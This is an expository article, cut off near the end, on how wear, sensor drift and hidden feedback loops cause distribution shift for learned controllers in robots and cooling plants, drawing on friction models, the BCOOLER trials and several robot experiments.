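# Wear, drift and hidden feedback loops as causes of distribution shift in deployed learned controllers

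## What is a learned controller, and when does its data stop matching its training?

A learned controller is a function that turns measurements of a machine into commands for it. Its parameters are set by training on data instead of being derived by an engineer. The function is usually a neural network, often trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries commands, scores the results with a numerical reward, and adjusts the function to increase that reward. Walking robots use such controllers, and engineers have tried them on the cooling plants of large buildings.

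The training data comes from a simulator or from records of past operation. Once installed, the controller runs a physical machine that is subject to wear (lasting physical change caused by use) and drift (slow change in the machine or its sensors, whatever the cause). The data that reaches the controller can then differ from its training data, which researchers call distribution shift.

### The closed loop

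One example of a controlled machine is a robot arm that a motor holds level. A sensor at the joint measures the arm's angle a hundred times a second, and after each measurement the controller sets the motor's torque. Control engineers call the controlled machine, here the arm with its motor and gears, the *plant*. The rule that turns measurements into commands is the *policy*. Plant and policy together make a *closed loop*, because the torque moves the arm and the arm's new angle determines the next torque. Åström and Murray (2006) warn in *Feedback Systems*, a textbook draft, that simple cause-and-effect reasoning becomes circular here, so one must analyse the loop as a whole.

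The arm's *state* consists of its angle and its speed. Write x(k) for the state at time step k and u(k) for the command. The plant then follows a rule of the form

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), p)

where p stands for the physical parameters: the arm's mass and length, the friction in the joint, the torque that the motor delivers per ampere. Suppose the arm weighs one kilogram, with all the weight half a metre from the joint. It needs about 4.9 newton-metres of torque to stay level. Let it swing through the level position at 1 radian per second while the motor supplies exactly that torque. Gravity and motor cancel, so only friction changes the speed. With a friction coefficient of 0.25 newton-metre-seconds, the speed one hundredth of a second later is 0.99 radians per second. Double the friction and it is 0.98. State and command were the same in both cases, and the next state differs because p differs.

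If the policy π computes the command from the state, the closed loop follows x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k)), p). An *operating point*, or equilibrium, is a state that this rule maps to itself. For the arm, this means it is level, its speed is zero, and the torque matches the weight. FBSwiki's *Dynamic Behavior*, a chapter summary on the textbook's companion site, calls an equilibrium stable if a system that starts near it stays near it, and asymptotically stable if the system also converges to it. Engineers often shorten "asymptotically stable" to "stable", and an arm that has to return to level after a knock needs this stronger property. Since p appears in the closed-loop rule, the operating point's location and stability both depend on the condition of the hardware as well as on the policy.

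### Why hidden wear looks like a changing plant

Reinforcement learning models this loop as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of sets of states and actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The next state depends only on the present state and action, and the standard version also assumes that P never changes. *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this second assumption, called stationarity, as the foundation of most current algorithms.

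In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, the policy receives an observation instead of the state, and an observation function gives the probability of each observation in each state. Most real machines fit this description. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) list nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulation. They point out that a physical system usually has no sensor for the wear on its motors and joints or for the build-up in its pipes. They write that such hidden quantities often make the plant appear to change over time, as when a pump loses efficiency. Hidden quantities can also look like randomness, as when each robot in a fleet behaves a little differently.

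Suppose friction in the arm rises with use according to a fixed law, p(k+1) = g(p(k), x(k), u(k)). If we could measure friction, we could add it to the state, and the enlarged state (x, p) would follow one unchanging rule. But the joint sensor measures only the angle, so in the recorded data the same angle, speed and torque lead to one result in January and another in June, and nothing in the record explains the difference. This is called *non-stationary dynamics*. *Adaptive World Models* (2024) presents two descriptions of such a world, one as stationary with a hidden state and the other as having a transition function that depends on time. The second is more popular in work on changing environments.

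Formally the choice makes little difference, but it affects which algorithms apply. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, acknowledge that a machine's whole life could be treated as one very large partially observable process. However, methods for such unending processes generally assume that every state can be revisited. Their counterexample is health care, where nobody can go back to past years. A worn gear does not return to its new condition either.

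*Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) uses an intermediate model, in which each instance of a task has its own hidden parameter vector that stays fixed for the duration of the task. Keeping the vector fixed makes it much easier to infer. This model suits a fleet of arms that left the factory with slightly different friction, but not a single arm whose friction rises while it works. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) instead lets an unobserved parameter vary smoothly over time, which is closer to wear.

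### Three kinds of shift

People use "distribution shift" for at least three different events in a loop like the arm's.

**The dynamics change.** The parameters p shift as the grease dries out, the gears loosen, and the motor delivers less torque per ampere. The same command in the same state then has a different effect. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) give the example of a delivery drone whose actuators slowly degrade, making its learned dynamics model's predictions dangerously inaccurate (*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*). They class this as concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outputs.

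**The measurements change.** The plant behaves as before, but a sensor gives a different reading for the same state. If the arm's angle sensor starts reading two degrees too high, a policy that drives the reading to zero will hold the arm two degrees too low, and the readings won't show the error.

**The visited states change.** The machine now spends its time in states that are rare or absent in the training data, though the plant and sensor are unchanged. Suppose the arm's records come from a cautious controller that never let it stray more than five degrees from level. A policy trained on those records may move faster and overshoot to twenty degrees, where it has no data. Sinha and colleagues describe a drone that collects data under a slow, conservative policy and later flies aggressively on models fitted to that data. An outside push can have the same effect. Reichlin, Marchetti and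 colleagues (2022) study robots that copy recorded expert actions and then leave the region those recordings cover in *Back to the Manifold*.

Researchers disagree about whether the third event counts as distributional shift. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for a change in one of five mechanisms that generate the data: the starting state, the observation mechanism, the transition dynamics, the reward, and the hardware or numerical precision with which the policy runs. They treat a change in visited states as an effect of learning or of a change in one of these mechanisms. Sinha and colleagues use the term more broadly and include shifts that the robot's own policy causes. The narrow definition is better for finding causes, but the broad one seems more useful for judging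 whether a frozen policy can be trusted, because a network with no data at twenty degrees is equally unreliable there whatever moved the arm to that angle.

Whether a change counts as a shift under the strict definition also depends on what the state includes. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule. They count no shift because the rule stays the same even as the scene changes. By the same reasoning, friction that rises under a fixed law is a shift in the dynamics only if the state does not include friction. Engineers who cannot measure friction have to treat its rise as a shift.

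Measurements alone may not distinguish the cases. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left side of a room with probability 0.7 and has an accurate camera. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera has become mirrored. The first image shows "left" with probability 0.7 in both periods, even though both the starting probabilities and the camera have changed. The fault can become detectable only when the agent moves and the image shifts in the wrong direction.

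A frozen policy can cause only one of the three shifts entirely by itself: the change in visited states. Where the plant goes depends on the commands it receives, so this shift needs no wear or sensor fault and can appear within seconds of switching on. The other two shifts occur through the policy only if its commands physically affect the hardware. Commands often affect the dynamics. Chandak and colleagues note that a robot's motors wear through natural corrosion but also according to how vigorous its past actions were. A policy with fixed weights can therefore change the plant it runs on, though more slowly and at a rate that depends on the parts. Commands have a weaker effect on sensors. A policy that works a motor hard also heats it, and the heat can disturb a nearby sensor, but much sensor drift would happen under any controller.

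Researchers classify wear differently. Chandak and colleagues call change from outside causes passive, change that results from the agent's own past actions active, and a mixture of the two hybrid. They class their example of a worn motor as hybrid. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper on reinforcement learning after deployment, list hardware ageing among the factors outside the agent's control and put change caused by actions under a separate heading. Their classification is right for a part that corrodes on a shelf, but for a gearbox it leaves out the wear caused by the agent's commands and the possibility that a different policy would have worn the gears less.

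### Training on a simulator and training on logs

A simulator is a program that approximates f and what the sensors would report. Training proceeds in *episodes*. In each one, the program places the simulated machine in a starting state, lets the current policy run it for a fixed time or until it fails, records the rewards and adjusts the network. According to the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), modern simulators run thousands of robots in parallel. In the survey's recipe, engineers follow simulated training with a trial on the real machine, then adjust the simulator's parameters and retrain.

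Aljalbout and colleagues define the *dynamics gap* as the average difference between the simulated and real distributions of next states, taken over the states and actions that occur on the real machine. They define the *perception gap* the same way for sensor readings. The *performance gap* is the difference in reward that a given policy earns in simulation and on the real machine. They treat it separately because a robust policy can lose little reward even when the simulator is quite wrong. On a machine that wears, the dynamics gap also changes over time, because the real dynamics keep changing after engineers have measured them.

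In the simplest form of simulator training, p has one value throughout. More often, engineers use *domain randomisation*: they train one policy on many simulated plants, with parameters drawn at random from ranges they choose. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) describes a policy trained this way to push a puck with a robot arm. At the start of each episode, the program drew parameters such as the mass of each link and the damping of each joint, and held them fixed until the episode ended. Of the 95 randomised parameters, only the time between actions and the sensor noise varied from step to step.

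Current work does much the same. In *GOTT* (2026), on robot hands that manipulate objects, the program redraws every physical parameter at each reset. An object's friction coefficient ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, and its mass from half to three times the nominal value. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (Zeng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) varies friction, default joint positions, the robot's centre of mass and the mass of its hands, and gives the robot occasional random shoves.

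The usual scheme draws the simulated parameters p from a chosen distribution and then sets p(k+1) = p(k) until the reset, so they never depend on what the policy does. Wear follows p(k+1) = g(p(k), x(k), u(k)), which does depend on the policy's actions. In simulation, a policy that loads the gearbox heavily gets the same distribution of gearboxes in the next episode as a gentle one, so training does not favor gentle use unless the engineers add a penalty for rough use to the reward.

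*Isaac Lab* (2025), a widely used kind of simulator that runs on graphics processors, lets users change most physical parameters while a simulation is running, so software does not force this choice. The reasons are more likely practical. An episode lasts seconds or minutes and wear takes weeks or years, so a constant p is nearly correct within one episode. The function g is also seldom known, and Aljalbout and colleagues report that simulators do not typically capture the changes in stiffness, backlash (play between gear teeth) and vibration that wear causes.

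Some plants have no adequate simulator, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite data-centre cooling as one too complex to model properly. For these plants, engineers use logs in which each entry records a state, the command given in it, the reward and the state that followed. The commands came from the human operators or conventional controller that ran the plant before. When the algorithm must work out the plant's behaviour entirely from such a fixed dataset, the problem is called offline reinforcement learning (*Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a report by DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane on live trials at two facilities, lists learning from this kind of data among the main difficulties.

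The log does not record p, which nobody controlled and which took whatever values the plant had during logging. A standard algorithm treats all the entries as samples from one transition function. If the log covers a year in which a pump lost a tenth of its flow, the fitted behaviour is a blend of the new pump and the worn one, but the policy takes over a plant with the worn pump. Later rounds of training can use fresher data. In the scheme that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe, the old controller's logs train a first policy, that policy runs the plant and produces a new log, which trains a second policy, and so on.

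### Train-then-fix

Between those rounds the policy usually stays frozen. Behdin and colleagues call this practice *train-then-fix*: engineers train a policy, stop all learning when they install it, and retrain only when performance has fallen. Their examples include TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s; AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol; and controllers for stratospheric balloons and for tokamaks, the ring-shaped machines that hold fusion plasma. In these cases, they write, the environment was stationary or easy to simulate accurately, or the deployment was too brief or too local for much drift to appear. They use the examples to argue against freezing policies, but the explanation holds without that argument. Unlike backgammon, whose rules are fixed, a chiller that has to run for fifteen years has a p that changes with wear.

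A frozen controller is one whose network weights no longer change. If the policy has memory, such as a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next, it can still respond differently as its recent measurements change, and Wibowo and colleagues count that as a form of adaptation. But the way the network turns a history of measurements into a command stays fixed, and it was learned from the plants in the training data.

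Using a fixed function lets engineers test exactly what will run before they install it. The weakness of this practice is the signal used to decide when to retrain. FBSwiki's *Introduction* notes that feedback can maintain the desired operation even when a system's parameters change. The arm with the drying joint may therefore hold level for months while its friction rises and its motor works harder at every correction. A rule that waits for performance to fall will not trigger retraining during that time.

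## How does equipment change while a controller runs it?

Friction is one of several quantities that change in a working machine. For the robot arm, the physics comes down to a balance of torques at the joint:

J·a = K·i − W − F(v)

J is the arm's inertia (0.25 kilogram-metres squared for one kilogram at half a metre), a is its angular acceleration, i is the motor current, K is the motor's torque per ampere, W is the torque due to the arm's weight, and F(v) is the friction at speed v. *Learning-based adaption of robotic friction models* (Scholl, Iskandar and colleagues, 2023) gives the same balance for a robot with many joints, adding terms for the forces that moving joints exert on one another and for contact with outside objects. Training fits a policy to particular values of these terms, and each kind of physical change alters a different one.

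### What each change alters

Friction itself has several parts. A common formula, which Scholl and colleagues give, is

F(v) = sign(v)·[Fc + (Fs − Fc)·exp(−|v/vs|^δ)] + Fv·v

Fs is static friction, the torque it takes to start a resting joint. Once the joint moves, friction falls towards the lower Coulomb level Fc. This drop is called the Stribeck effect, and vs and δ set how quickly it happens. The last term, viscous friction, grows with speed and damps the motion. Its coefficient, Fv, was 0.25 newton-metre-seconds for the arm in the earlier example, and a rise in Fv makes the arm sluggish. The arm sticks when Fs rises. For example, if Fs is 0.3 newton-metres, an arm at rest does not respond to any correction smaller than that.

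These values also depend on temperature, because grease thins as it warms. Bauer, Neher and colleagues (2026), in *Lubricant Temperature Observer for Gearboxes in Industrial Robots*, cite an earlier finding that a difference of 50 kelvins changes the friction parameters by 40 to 60%. Friction heats a gearbox whenever it runs. They ran a test rig representing the base joint of a heavy-payload robot at constant speed. The grease started at about 20 °C, warmed quickly for about four minutes and then steadily until they stopped at 50 °C. Standard industrial robots have no sensor for gearbox temperature, so this temperature is one of the hidden quantities that make a plant appear to change over time.

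Backlash, the gap between gear teeth, breaks the assumption that the motor and arm move together. When the load on the gears reverses, the motor turns through the gap before the arm moves. A level arm is partly protected because its weight keeps the teeth pressed against one side, but the load on an arm balanced upright changes direction each time it tips past vertical. Sensor placement can hide the problem. According to LINK-SIC's *Past Work*, a summary of research at a Swedish centre that works with the robot maker ABB, a standard robot controller measures only the angles of the motor shafts. On such a robot, the gap can widen and the tool can move off target while the measured angles stay correct.

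A weaker motor has a lower K. If K falls by 5%, the current that used to produce the 4.9 newton-metres needed to hold the arm up produces only about 4.66. The arm then begins to drop, accelerating at about 1 radian per second squared, until feedback adds current.

Aljalbout and colleagues explain that the maximum torque a joint can produce falls with battery voltage, which sags under load and also varies with the temperature and age of the cells. A robot that moves gently may never reach this torque limit, but one that jumps or accelerates hard will, and its legs or arms will then fall short of the motion the policy commanded.

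A chiller in a cooling plant works like a large refrigerator. It cools water for a building and moves the heat into a second water loop, which carries it to a cooling tower outside. The heat crosses the metal surfaces of heat exchangers at a rate Q = U·A·ΔT, where A is the surface area, ΔT is the temperature difference across the surface, and U measures how easily heat passes. Mineral scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion foul the surface and lower U. If an exchanger has to pass 1,000 kilowatts and U·A is 200 kilowatts per degree, it needs a difference of 5 degrees. If fouling lowers U by a fifth, it needs 6.25 degrees. The chiller's compressor must then work across a larger temperature difference, so it uses more electricity to deliver water at the same temperature.

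Sensor drift changes none of these physical terms, only the numbers that the policy receives.

### Trends, events and cycles

*Modular Parallel Manipulator for Long-Term Soft Robotic Data Collection* (Chin, Majidi and Gupta, 2024) sorts changes in dynamics by their pattern over time. *Trends*, such as material degradation or heat build-up, are gradual and do not repeat. *Events*, such as damage, repair, a replaced part or a restart, are sudden changes. *Cycles*, such as the daily rise and fall of a workshop's temperature, repeat.

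Chin and colleagues show that sunlight gradually aged a soft foam manipulator until the same motion no longer completed a simple pushing task. The manipulator ran open loop, meaning that nothing measured the result and corrected the next movement, so the experiment doesn't show how much feedback would have compensated for the ageing. Chin and colleagues also distinguish ageing from *hysteresis*, in which a material's response depends on its recent loading. A policy that receives its last few measurements can in principle allow for hysteresis, but ageing is harder to handle because it also changes how the material responds to recent loading.

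When a robot works by day and stops at night, its gearbox warms and cools in a daily cycle. The average values that Bauer and colleagues fitted for their rig imply that a stopped gearbox loses about two-thirds of its excess temperature in 75 minutes, though their real gearbox stayed warmer than the fitted model predicted throughout a 12-hour cool-down. A robot's grease is therefore still warm after a lunch break but cold on Monday morning.

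Maintenance usually reverses a trend abruptly. Cleaning a heat exchanger restores its overall heat transfer coefficient, U, within hours after months of decline. Fresh grease or a new gearbox reduces friction in the same way. A plot of friction over a few years would show a daily ripple on a slow rise, with a drop at each service.

Maintenance can cause a distribution shift for a controller that has adapted to a worn machine. Suppose the arm's viscous friction doubled over a year to 0.5 newton-metre-seconds, and engineers retrained the policy to supply the extra torque. At 1 radian per second, the policy adds 0.5 newton-metres to overcome friction. If a technician then renews the grease and restores the original friction, half of that torque is surplus and pushes the arm faster than intended. Such jumps often happen at times unrelated to the machine's state. *On Modeling and Diagnosis of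 Friction and Wear in Industrial Robots*, a thesis from the Swedish work with ABB, describes robot servicing as either preventive or corrective, with little consideration of the robot's actual condition.

### Friction in an ageing robot joint

Friction depends on heat, load and wear together, so it is hard to tell how much of a change in friction is due to wear. Bittencourt and Axelsson (2014), in *Modeling and Experiment Design for Identification of Wear in a Robot Joint*, studied this with accelerated wear tests, which age a joint faster than normal service would. During the tests they measured friction in dedicated experiments at constant speed. At constant speed a = 0, so the balance becomes K·i = W + F(v), and subtracting the known weight W from the motor's torque K·i gives the friction F(v) at that speed. Measuring at several speeds gives the friction curve, and remeasuring the curve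 as the joint ages shows how wear changes it.

Variation in temperature and load changed friction more than wear did. The comparison depends on how far the joint had worn and how widely temperature and load varied, so another robot doing different work could give a different ratio. The result is consistent with the 40 to 60% change in friction that Bauer and colleagues cite for a temperature change of 50 kelvins, which would make the effect of wear hard to distinguish.

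Suppose a new joint has a viscous friction of 1 unit when cold and 0.5 when warm. If wear raises both values by 20%, the worn joint has 1.2 units when cold and 0.6 when warm. When it is warm at midday, the worn joint has much less friction than the new one had on a cold morning, so anyone judging wear by friction alone would conclude that the joint had improved. Methods for estimating wear from friction data therefore have to account for temperature and load.

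Based on the same numbers, a frozen policy trained on the new joint in all weathers should first encounter unfamiliar friction on cold starts. Its training covered friction between 0.5 and 1 unit, and the worn joint stays within that range for most of the working day, leaving it only when cold. Training across a wide range of temperatures therefore gives some unplanned protection against moderate wear. This reasoning applies only to friction, because warming the grease does not close a worn gear's backlash.

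Errors in the friction model can also affect safety. Many robots lack force sensors, and Scholl and colleagues describe how such a robot can estimate contact by calculating the torque that its own motion, weight and friction should require and attributing any additional torque to an outside force. If friction has risen by 0.25 newton-metres since the model was fitted, the robot will wrongly estimate an outside torque of 0.25 newton-metres when nothing is touching the arm. In *Joint Dynamics and Adaptive Feedforward Control of Lightweight Industrial Robots*, Madsen lists safety, control of motion and force, and programming by guiding the arm by hand as the immediate concerns when wear and temperature change the joints of collaborative robots, which work close to people.

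A friction model can also fail on a joint that has not worn. Scholl and colleagues trained a neural network on simple movements and found that it failed when the joints reversed direction, moved together or carried varying loads. That failure comes from states missing from the training data, but it could look much like wear in a log of prediction errors.

Few measurements of wear cover a joint's whole life because they are slow to make. *Incipient fault diagnosis for robot manipulators based on evolution of friction characteristics* describes the experiments behind this kind of wear estimator as costly. A robot has to run continuously under high load for several months or years until it fails, and each joint needs its own tests.

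### Two cooling plants under a learned controller

BCOOLER, a learned controller from DeepMind, Google and Trane, ran real cooling equipment for months. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes trials at two sites: a university plant that cooled several campus buildings, and a plant that served a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

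Every five minutes BCOOLER received 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as the temperature of the chilled water and the number of pumps to run. It generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings, and ten neural networks predicted how much energy each would use over the next 15 minutes and whether it would break an operating limit. The program discarded combinations that risked breaking a limit and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty where the networks disagreed. About 5% of the time it tried a promising but uncertain combination to learn from it. The team retrained the networks every day on data up to the day before, so BCOOLER was not a policy trained once and then left fixed.

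Each trial lasted three months, with BCOOLER and Trane's existing rule-based controller running the plant on alternate days. The team compared hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling demand, leaving out the first two hours after each handover. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned the rule-based controller before the trials, so the savings over an ordinary plant might have been larger.

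The equipment kept changing while BCOOLER ran it. The paper reports that fouling reduces a chiller's capacity and performance over months to years, and that efficiency rises immediately after cleaning. Temperature sensors also drifted, which the team could see by comparing two sensors on the same water. When only one chiller runs, the water leaving it should be the same temperature as the water in the shared pipe downstream, apart from small differences due to location. In the plant's records the two readings disagreed, and recalibrating the chiller sensors at one point made the relation between them jump. The software that passed BCOOLER's settings to the equipment also changed several times during the live experiment.

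BCOOLER could compensate for some of the sensor error. In one case the chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the master sensor, which operators used to check the 45°F limit. With the chiller set to 45°F, the master sensor therefore read 43°F, and the water was colder than necessary. BCOOLER saved energy by setting the chiller to 47°F, which brought the master sensor's reading to 45°F, still within the limit.

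That correction would become an error if a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor to match the master. A setting of 47°F would then deliver 47°F water, two degrees over the limit. Daily retraining might correct this slowly, because the plant produces only about 300 data points a day. After one day, data from the recalibrated sensor would make up roughly 3% of a month's training set of about 10,000 points. The networks could adjust faster if their inputs included both sensors' readings and they had learned to use the difference. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* doesn't measure how long recovery took.

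The trials also could not isolate how much drift reduced performance. To measure this, the team would have needed to run a frozen copy of the policy alongside the retrained one until both had run under a full range of weather and demand. They judged such side-by-side tests infeasible in the time they had, so they reported no comparisons of BCOOLER with and without its individual features. Because the two controllers ran on alternating days, both worked with almost the same fouling and sensor error, which makes the comparison of energy use fair but largely cancels the effect of slow drift. The three months of trials were also short for drift that takes months to years to develop.

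Cumulative savings at one site rose during the trial. The team offers three possible explanations: better models from more data, software fixes, and autumn weather that left more room for savings. The team could not separate these effects in the trial, so the rise is not clear evidence that retraining kept up with changes in the plant.

### The same policy on a second robot

*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how a hardware change affects a learned policy. It used a small robot, built at Keen Technologies, that plays Atari video games with a real joystick. A camera films the game on a small screen, a neural network chooses one of eighteen joystick actions, and three motors move the stick and press the button. The system costs under $1,000 and learns on the physical robot, without a simulator.

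The plastic gears in the robots' first motors wore out, some screws worked loose, and a plastic part that connected a motor to the stick broke. The joysticks also wore out because the motor settings made the robots jerk them. With metal gears, thread-locking compound and smoother motor settings, the robots ran for weeks without significant wear.

For the main comparison, the program spent six hours learning each of six games (Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo). Javed and colleagues then tested each saved policy on the robot and joystick it had learned with, and afterward on another robot and joystick of the same design. All six policies did worse on the second set of equipment.

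The largest losses came in games that need precise timing. In Pong, the policy moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. The robot takes about 165 milliseconds to move the joystick after an image appears, not counting the time the network takes to choose an action. To play well, a policy has to act early by about the right amount, and a second robot with slightly different motors or a slightly stiffer joystick would spoil that timing.

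When the team let the program continue learning on the second machine, its play improved on both of the games they tried.

This is good evidence that a learned policy can depend on details of one machine that its builders would consider negligible. It is less direct evidence about wear, because both machines were in working order and the change between them was sudden, whereas wear is gradual. The robot and joystick were also replaced together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. A badly worn machine may well differ more from its original condition than these two robots differed from each other, in which case wear could cause larger losses.

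Hardware changes do not always hurt performance so much. Chin and colleagues trained two policies to turn a knob with soft fingers, one using stiff urethane fingers and the other using much softer silicone ones. They then ran each policy ten times on each material. The urethane policy on urethane fingers did best, followed by the same policy on silicone fingers. The silicone policy on silicone fingers came last. They attribute this to soft fingers bending unpredictably, which makes learning slower and the movements less reliable.

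Differences between the two tasks may explain the results. Each action in the knob task was a full finger sweep lasting about five seconds, and a somewhat softer finger still pushes the knob. The Atari program chose an action about fifteen times a second, and small errors could lose points in Pong. If so, wear should do the most harm to policies that work close to a machine's limits of timing and precision, though two small experiments on different robots can't confirm this.

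### What simulators include and leave out

Six hours of learning on the real machine is practical for a joystick robot, but engineers train most robots in simulation, so it matters how the simulator handles these changes. Simulators have parameters for friction, mass and inertia, but Aljalbout and colleagues warn that the correct values are hard to measure. Other effects usually have no parameter. Most simulators assume that motors deliver torque instantly and in exact proportion to the command, but real motors lag, fail to respond to very small commands, and suffer from backlash, and gears make all of this worse. Simulators rarely model batteries, because a battery's voltage depends on its history in complicated ways.

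Simulated sensors are usually too simple in a similar way. Many simulators add random errors from a bell curve of fixed width, but real errors depend on temperature and motion, and one error tends to resemble the next. If an angle sensor makes independent random errors of about half a degree, the average of 100 readings is usually within about a twentieth of a degree of the truth, but averaging does not remove a drift of two degrees. A policy that learned to smooth out random noise has therefore had no practice with drift.

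| Change | What it alters | Usual pattern in time | Treatment in robot simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint friction and damping | Friction at each speed, F(v) | Slow trend from wear, daily cycle from heat, jump at service | Adjustable parameter, usually constant within an episode |
| Gear backlash | Link between motor and arm | Slow trend, jump at repair | Rarely included |
| Loss of motor torque | Torque per ampere, K | Cycle from heat, trend from age | Motor usually ideal |
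| Battery sag | Maximum torque | Cycle with charging and load, trend from age | Rarely included |
| Fouled heat exchanger | Heat passed per degree, U·A | Trend over months to years, jump at cleaning | Outside their scope; the BCOOLER team had no accurate plant simulator |
| Sensor drift | Measurements | Slow trend, jump at recalibration | Often missing, with simple random noise instead |

Aljalbout and colleagues expect that when wear or heat changes a robot whose policy learned in such a simulator, its performance will drift over time, or it will vibrate unexpectedly and become unstable. They base these warnings on how the machines work, and their survey gives no measured rates.

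If a simulator has a friction parameter, an engineer can raise it to represent a joint at a given stage of wear. Simulating how the joint wears over time requires the function g, and finding g for even one joint could mean repeating the long, costly wear tests.

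## What hidden feedback loops does a simulator leave out, and do they settle?

When a simulator redraws friction at random for every episode, how a policy drives the machine in one episode has no effect on the machine's condition in the next. On real equipment, the way a policy drives affects later wear, and a controller can also change the conditions it later faces in ways unrelated to wear.

The usual terms for such effects come from a software paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley and colleagues at Google, 2015), which distinguishes *direct* from *hidden* feedback loops. In a direct loop, a model selects its own future training data. For instance, a program that chooses which ads to display later learns only from clicks on the ads it chose. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the world. On a shopping page, one system may pick the products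 and another the reviews beside them. Changing either system alters what visitors click, and therefore the other's data, although no code connects the two.

For a physical plant, it helps to use "hidden feedback loop" more broadly, to mean any path missing from the training setup by which a controller's actions change the dynamics or data it later encounters. Commands can wear the hardware, which changes the plant. The policy's logs can become training data for the next policy, which Sculley calls a direct loop. Other controllers, safety layers or operators can adapt to the policy, which is a hidden loop in Sculley's original sense. Wear fits neither of Sculley's categories well, because it involves only one learning system and acts through the machine's own parts.

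### Commands that wear the machine

Policies trained by reinforcement learning often produce jerky commands. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) reports this even in a one-dimensional, noise-free toy problem. The policy had to follow a target, and the ideal command was equal to the remaining error, but the trained policies switched between large commands in opposite directions. A reward for accurate tracking does not penalize these reversals. On a real motor, they draw current, which heats the windings, and they load the gear teeth on alternating sides.

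The team then flew a quadrotor drone with policies trained in simulation. The best policy from an earlier project, Neuroflight, drew an average of 22.87 amperes. A conventional PID controller, which computes its command from the error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, drew 8.07 amperes. Ten policies trained with the team's method averaged 4.86 amperes.

The method subtracts two penalties from the training objective J:

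J − λT·‖π(s) − π(s′)‖ − λS·‖π(s) − π(s̄)‖

Here s′ is the state one step after s, and s̄ is a copy of s with small random errors added. The first penalty discourages abrupt changes from one command to the next, and the second discourages different commands in nearly identical states. Smoother control reduced tracking accuracy, with an average error of 9.28 degrees per second, compared with 5.19 for the Neuroflight policy.

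Heat in a motor winding rises with the square of the current. If the current in each motor fell in the same proportion as the drone's total, the windings produced about 1/22 as much heat under the smooth policies. Mysore and colleagues write that their method significantly reduced heating and wear, but they report no temperatures and no inspection of the motors. Their flights are good evidence that the choice of policy can change the electrical load almost fivefold, but the effect of that load on wear is only plausible on mechanical grounds.

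It is less clear how much of the roughness appears only on real hardware. *How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020) describes the Neuroflight reward as producing smooth control in simulation but rapid oscillation, significant motor heating and power drain in flight. However, Mysore and colleagues scored the Neuroflight policy's roughness at 3.23 in simulation and 4.3 in flight, compared with 0.29 and 0.4 for the PID controller. By that measure, the policy was already rough in the simulator, where rough commands do no damage. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025) still lists overheating and mechanical failure among the risks of transferred policies, and uses similar smoothness penalties.

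Physical wear is easier to see on the Open Ant, a 1.2-kilogram four-legged robot that can learn to walk from its own experience in about an hour. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the robot gradually wore holes in its feet while learning. It also ground fine dust off the fibreboard floor, and the dust built up and changed the friction under its feet. The robot therefore changed both its feet and the floor as it learned to walk. The team covered the feet with flexible printed "socks". The paper gives no wear rates and does not compare gentle with rough policies, so it shows that the loop exists but not how strong it is.

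The designers also chose motors larger than a robot of this size normally needs. Standing on two legs takes about 0.66 newton-metres at each knee, and the motor can supply 0.82 continuously. A cheaper version of the robot needs 0.54 but has motors rated for only 0.28, and its knee motors repeatedly gave overheating warnings in early experiments. In a separate stress test, with a heavy load stalling the joints, one of the cheaper motors reached its limit of 72 °C and shut down after about 30 minutes. That test measured the motor's thermal margin, not the effect of a learned policy. Larger motors reduce the wear that a controller's commands cause but do not eliminate it, and they add weight and expense.

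### Training on data that the policy produced

The Open Ant's policy also generates its own training data. Soft actor-critic, one of the algorithms that Lupu and colleagues ran on the robot, stores each step of experience and trains on samples from the store. At one step every 0.12 seconds, an 80-minute trial produces 40,000 entries. The store has room for a million, so the program never discards any. Steps taken on intact feet stay in the training set with steps taken on worn ones, and the algorithm fits a blend of the two.

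BCOOLER's daily retraining created the same feedback loop at the scale of a building, but the controller occasionally tried settings with uncertain effects, which kept some variety in the logged data.

Performance in such a loop can drop suddenly for reasons other than changes in the hardware. Lupu and colleagues saw the robot's reward fall to nearly zero in occasional runs and later recover, for reasons they could not identify. The same thing happened in their simulator, where the robot's feet do not wear.

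In *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) worked out the possible long-run effects of a feedback loop through data. They studied prediction rather than control. In one of their examples, a model's house price estimates influence what buyers pay, and those sales then train the next version of the model.

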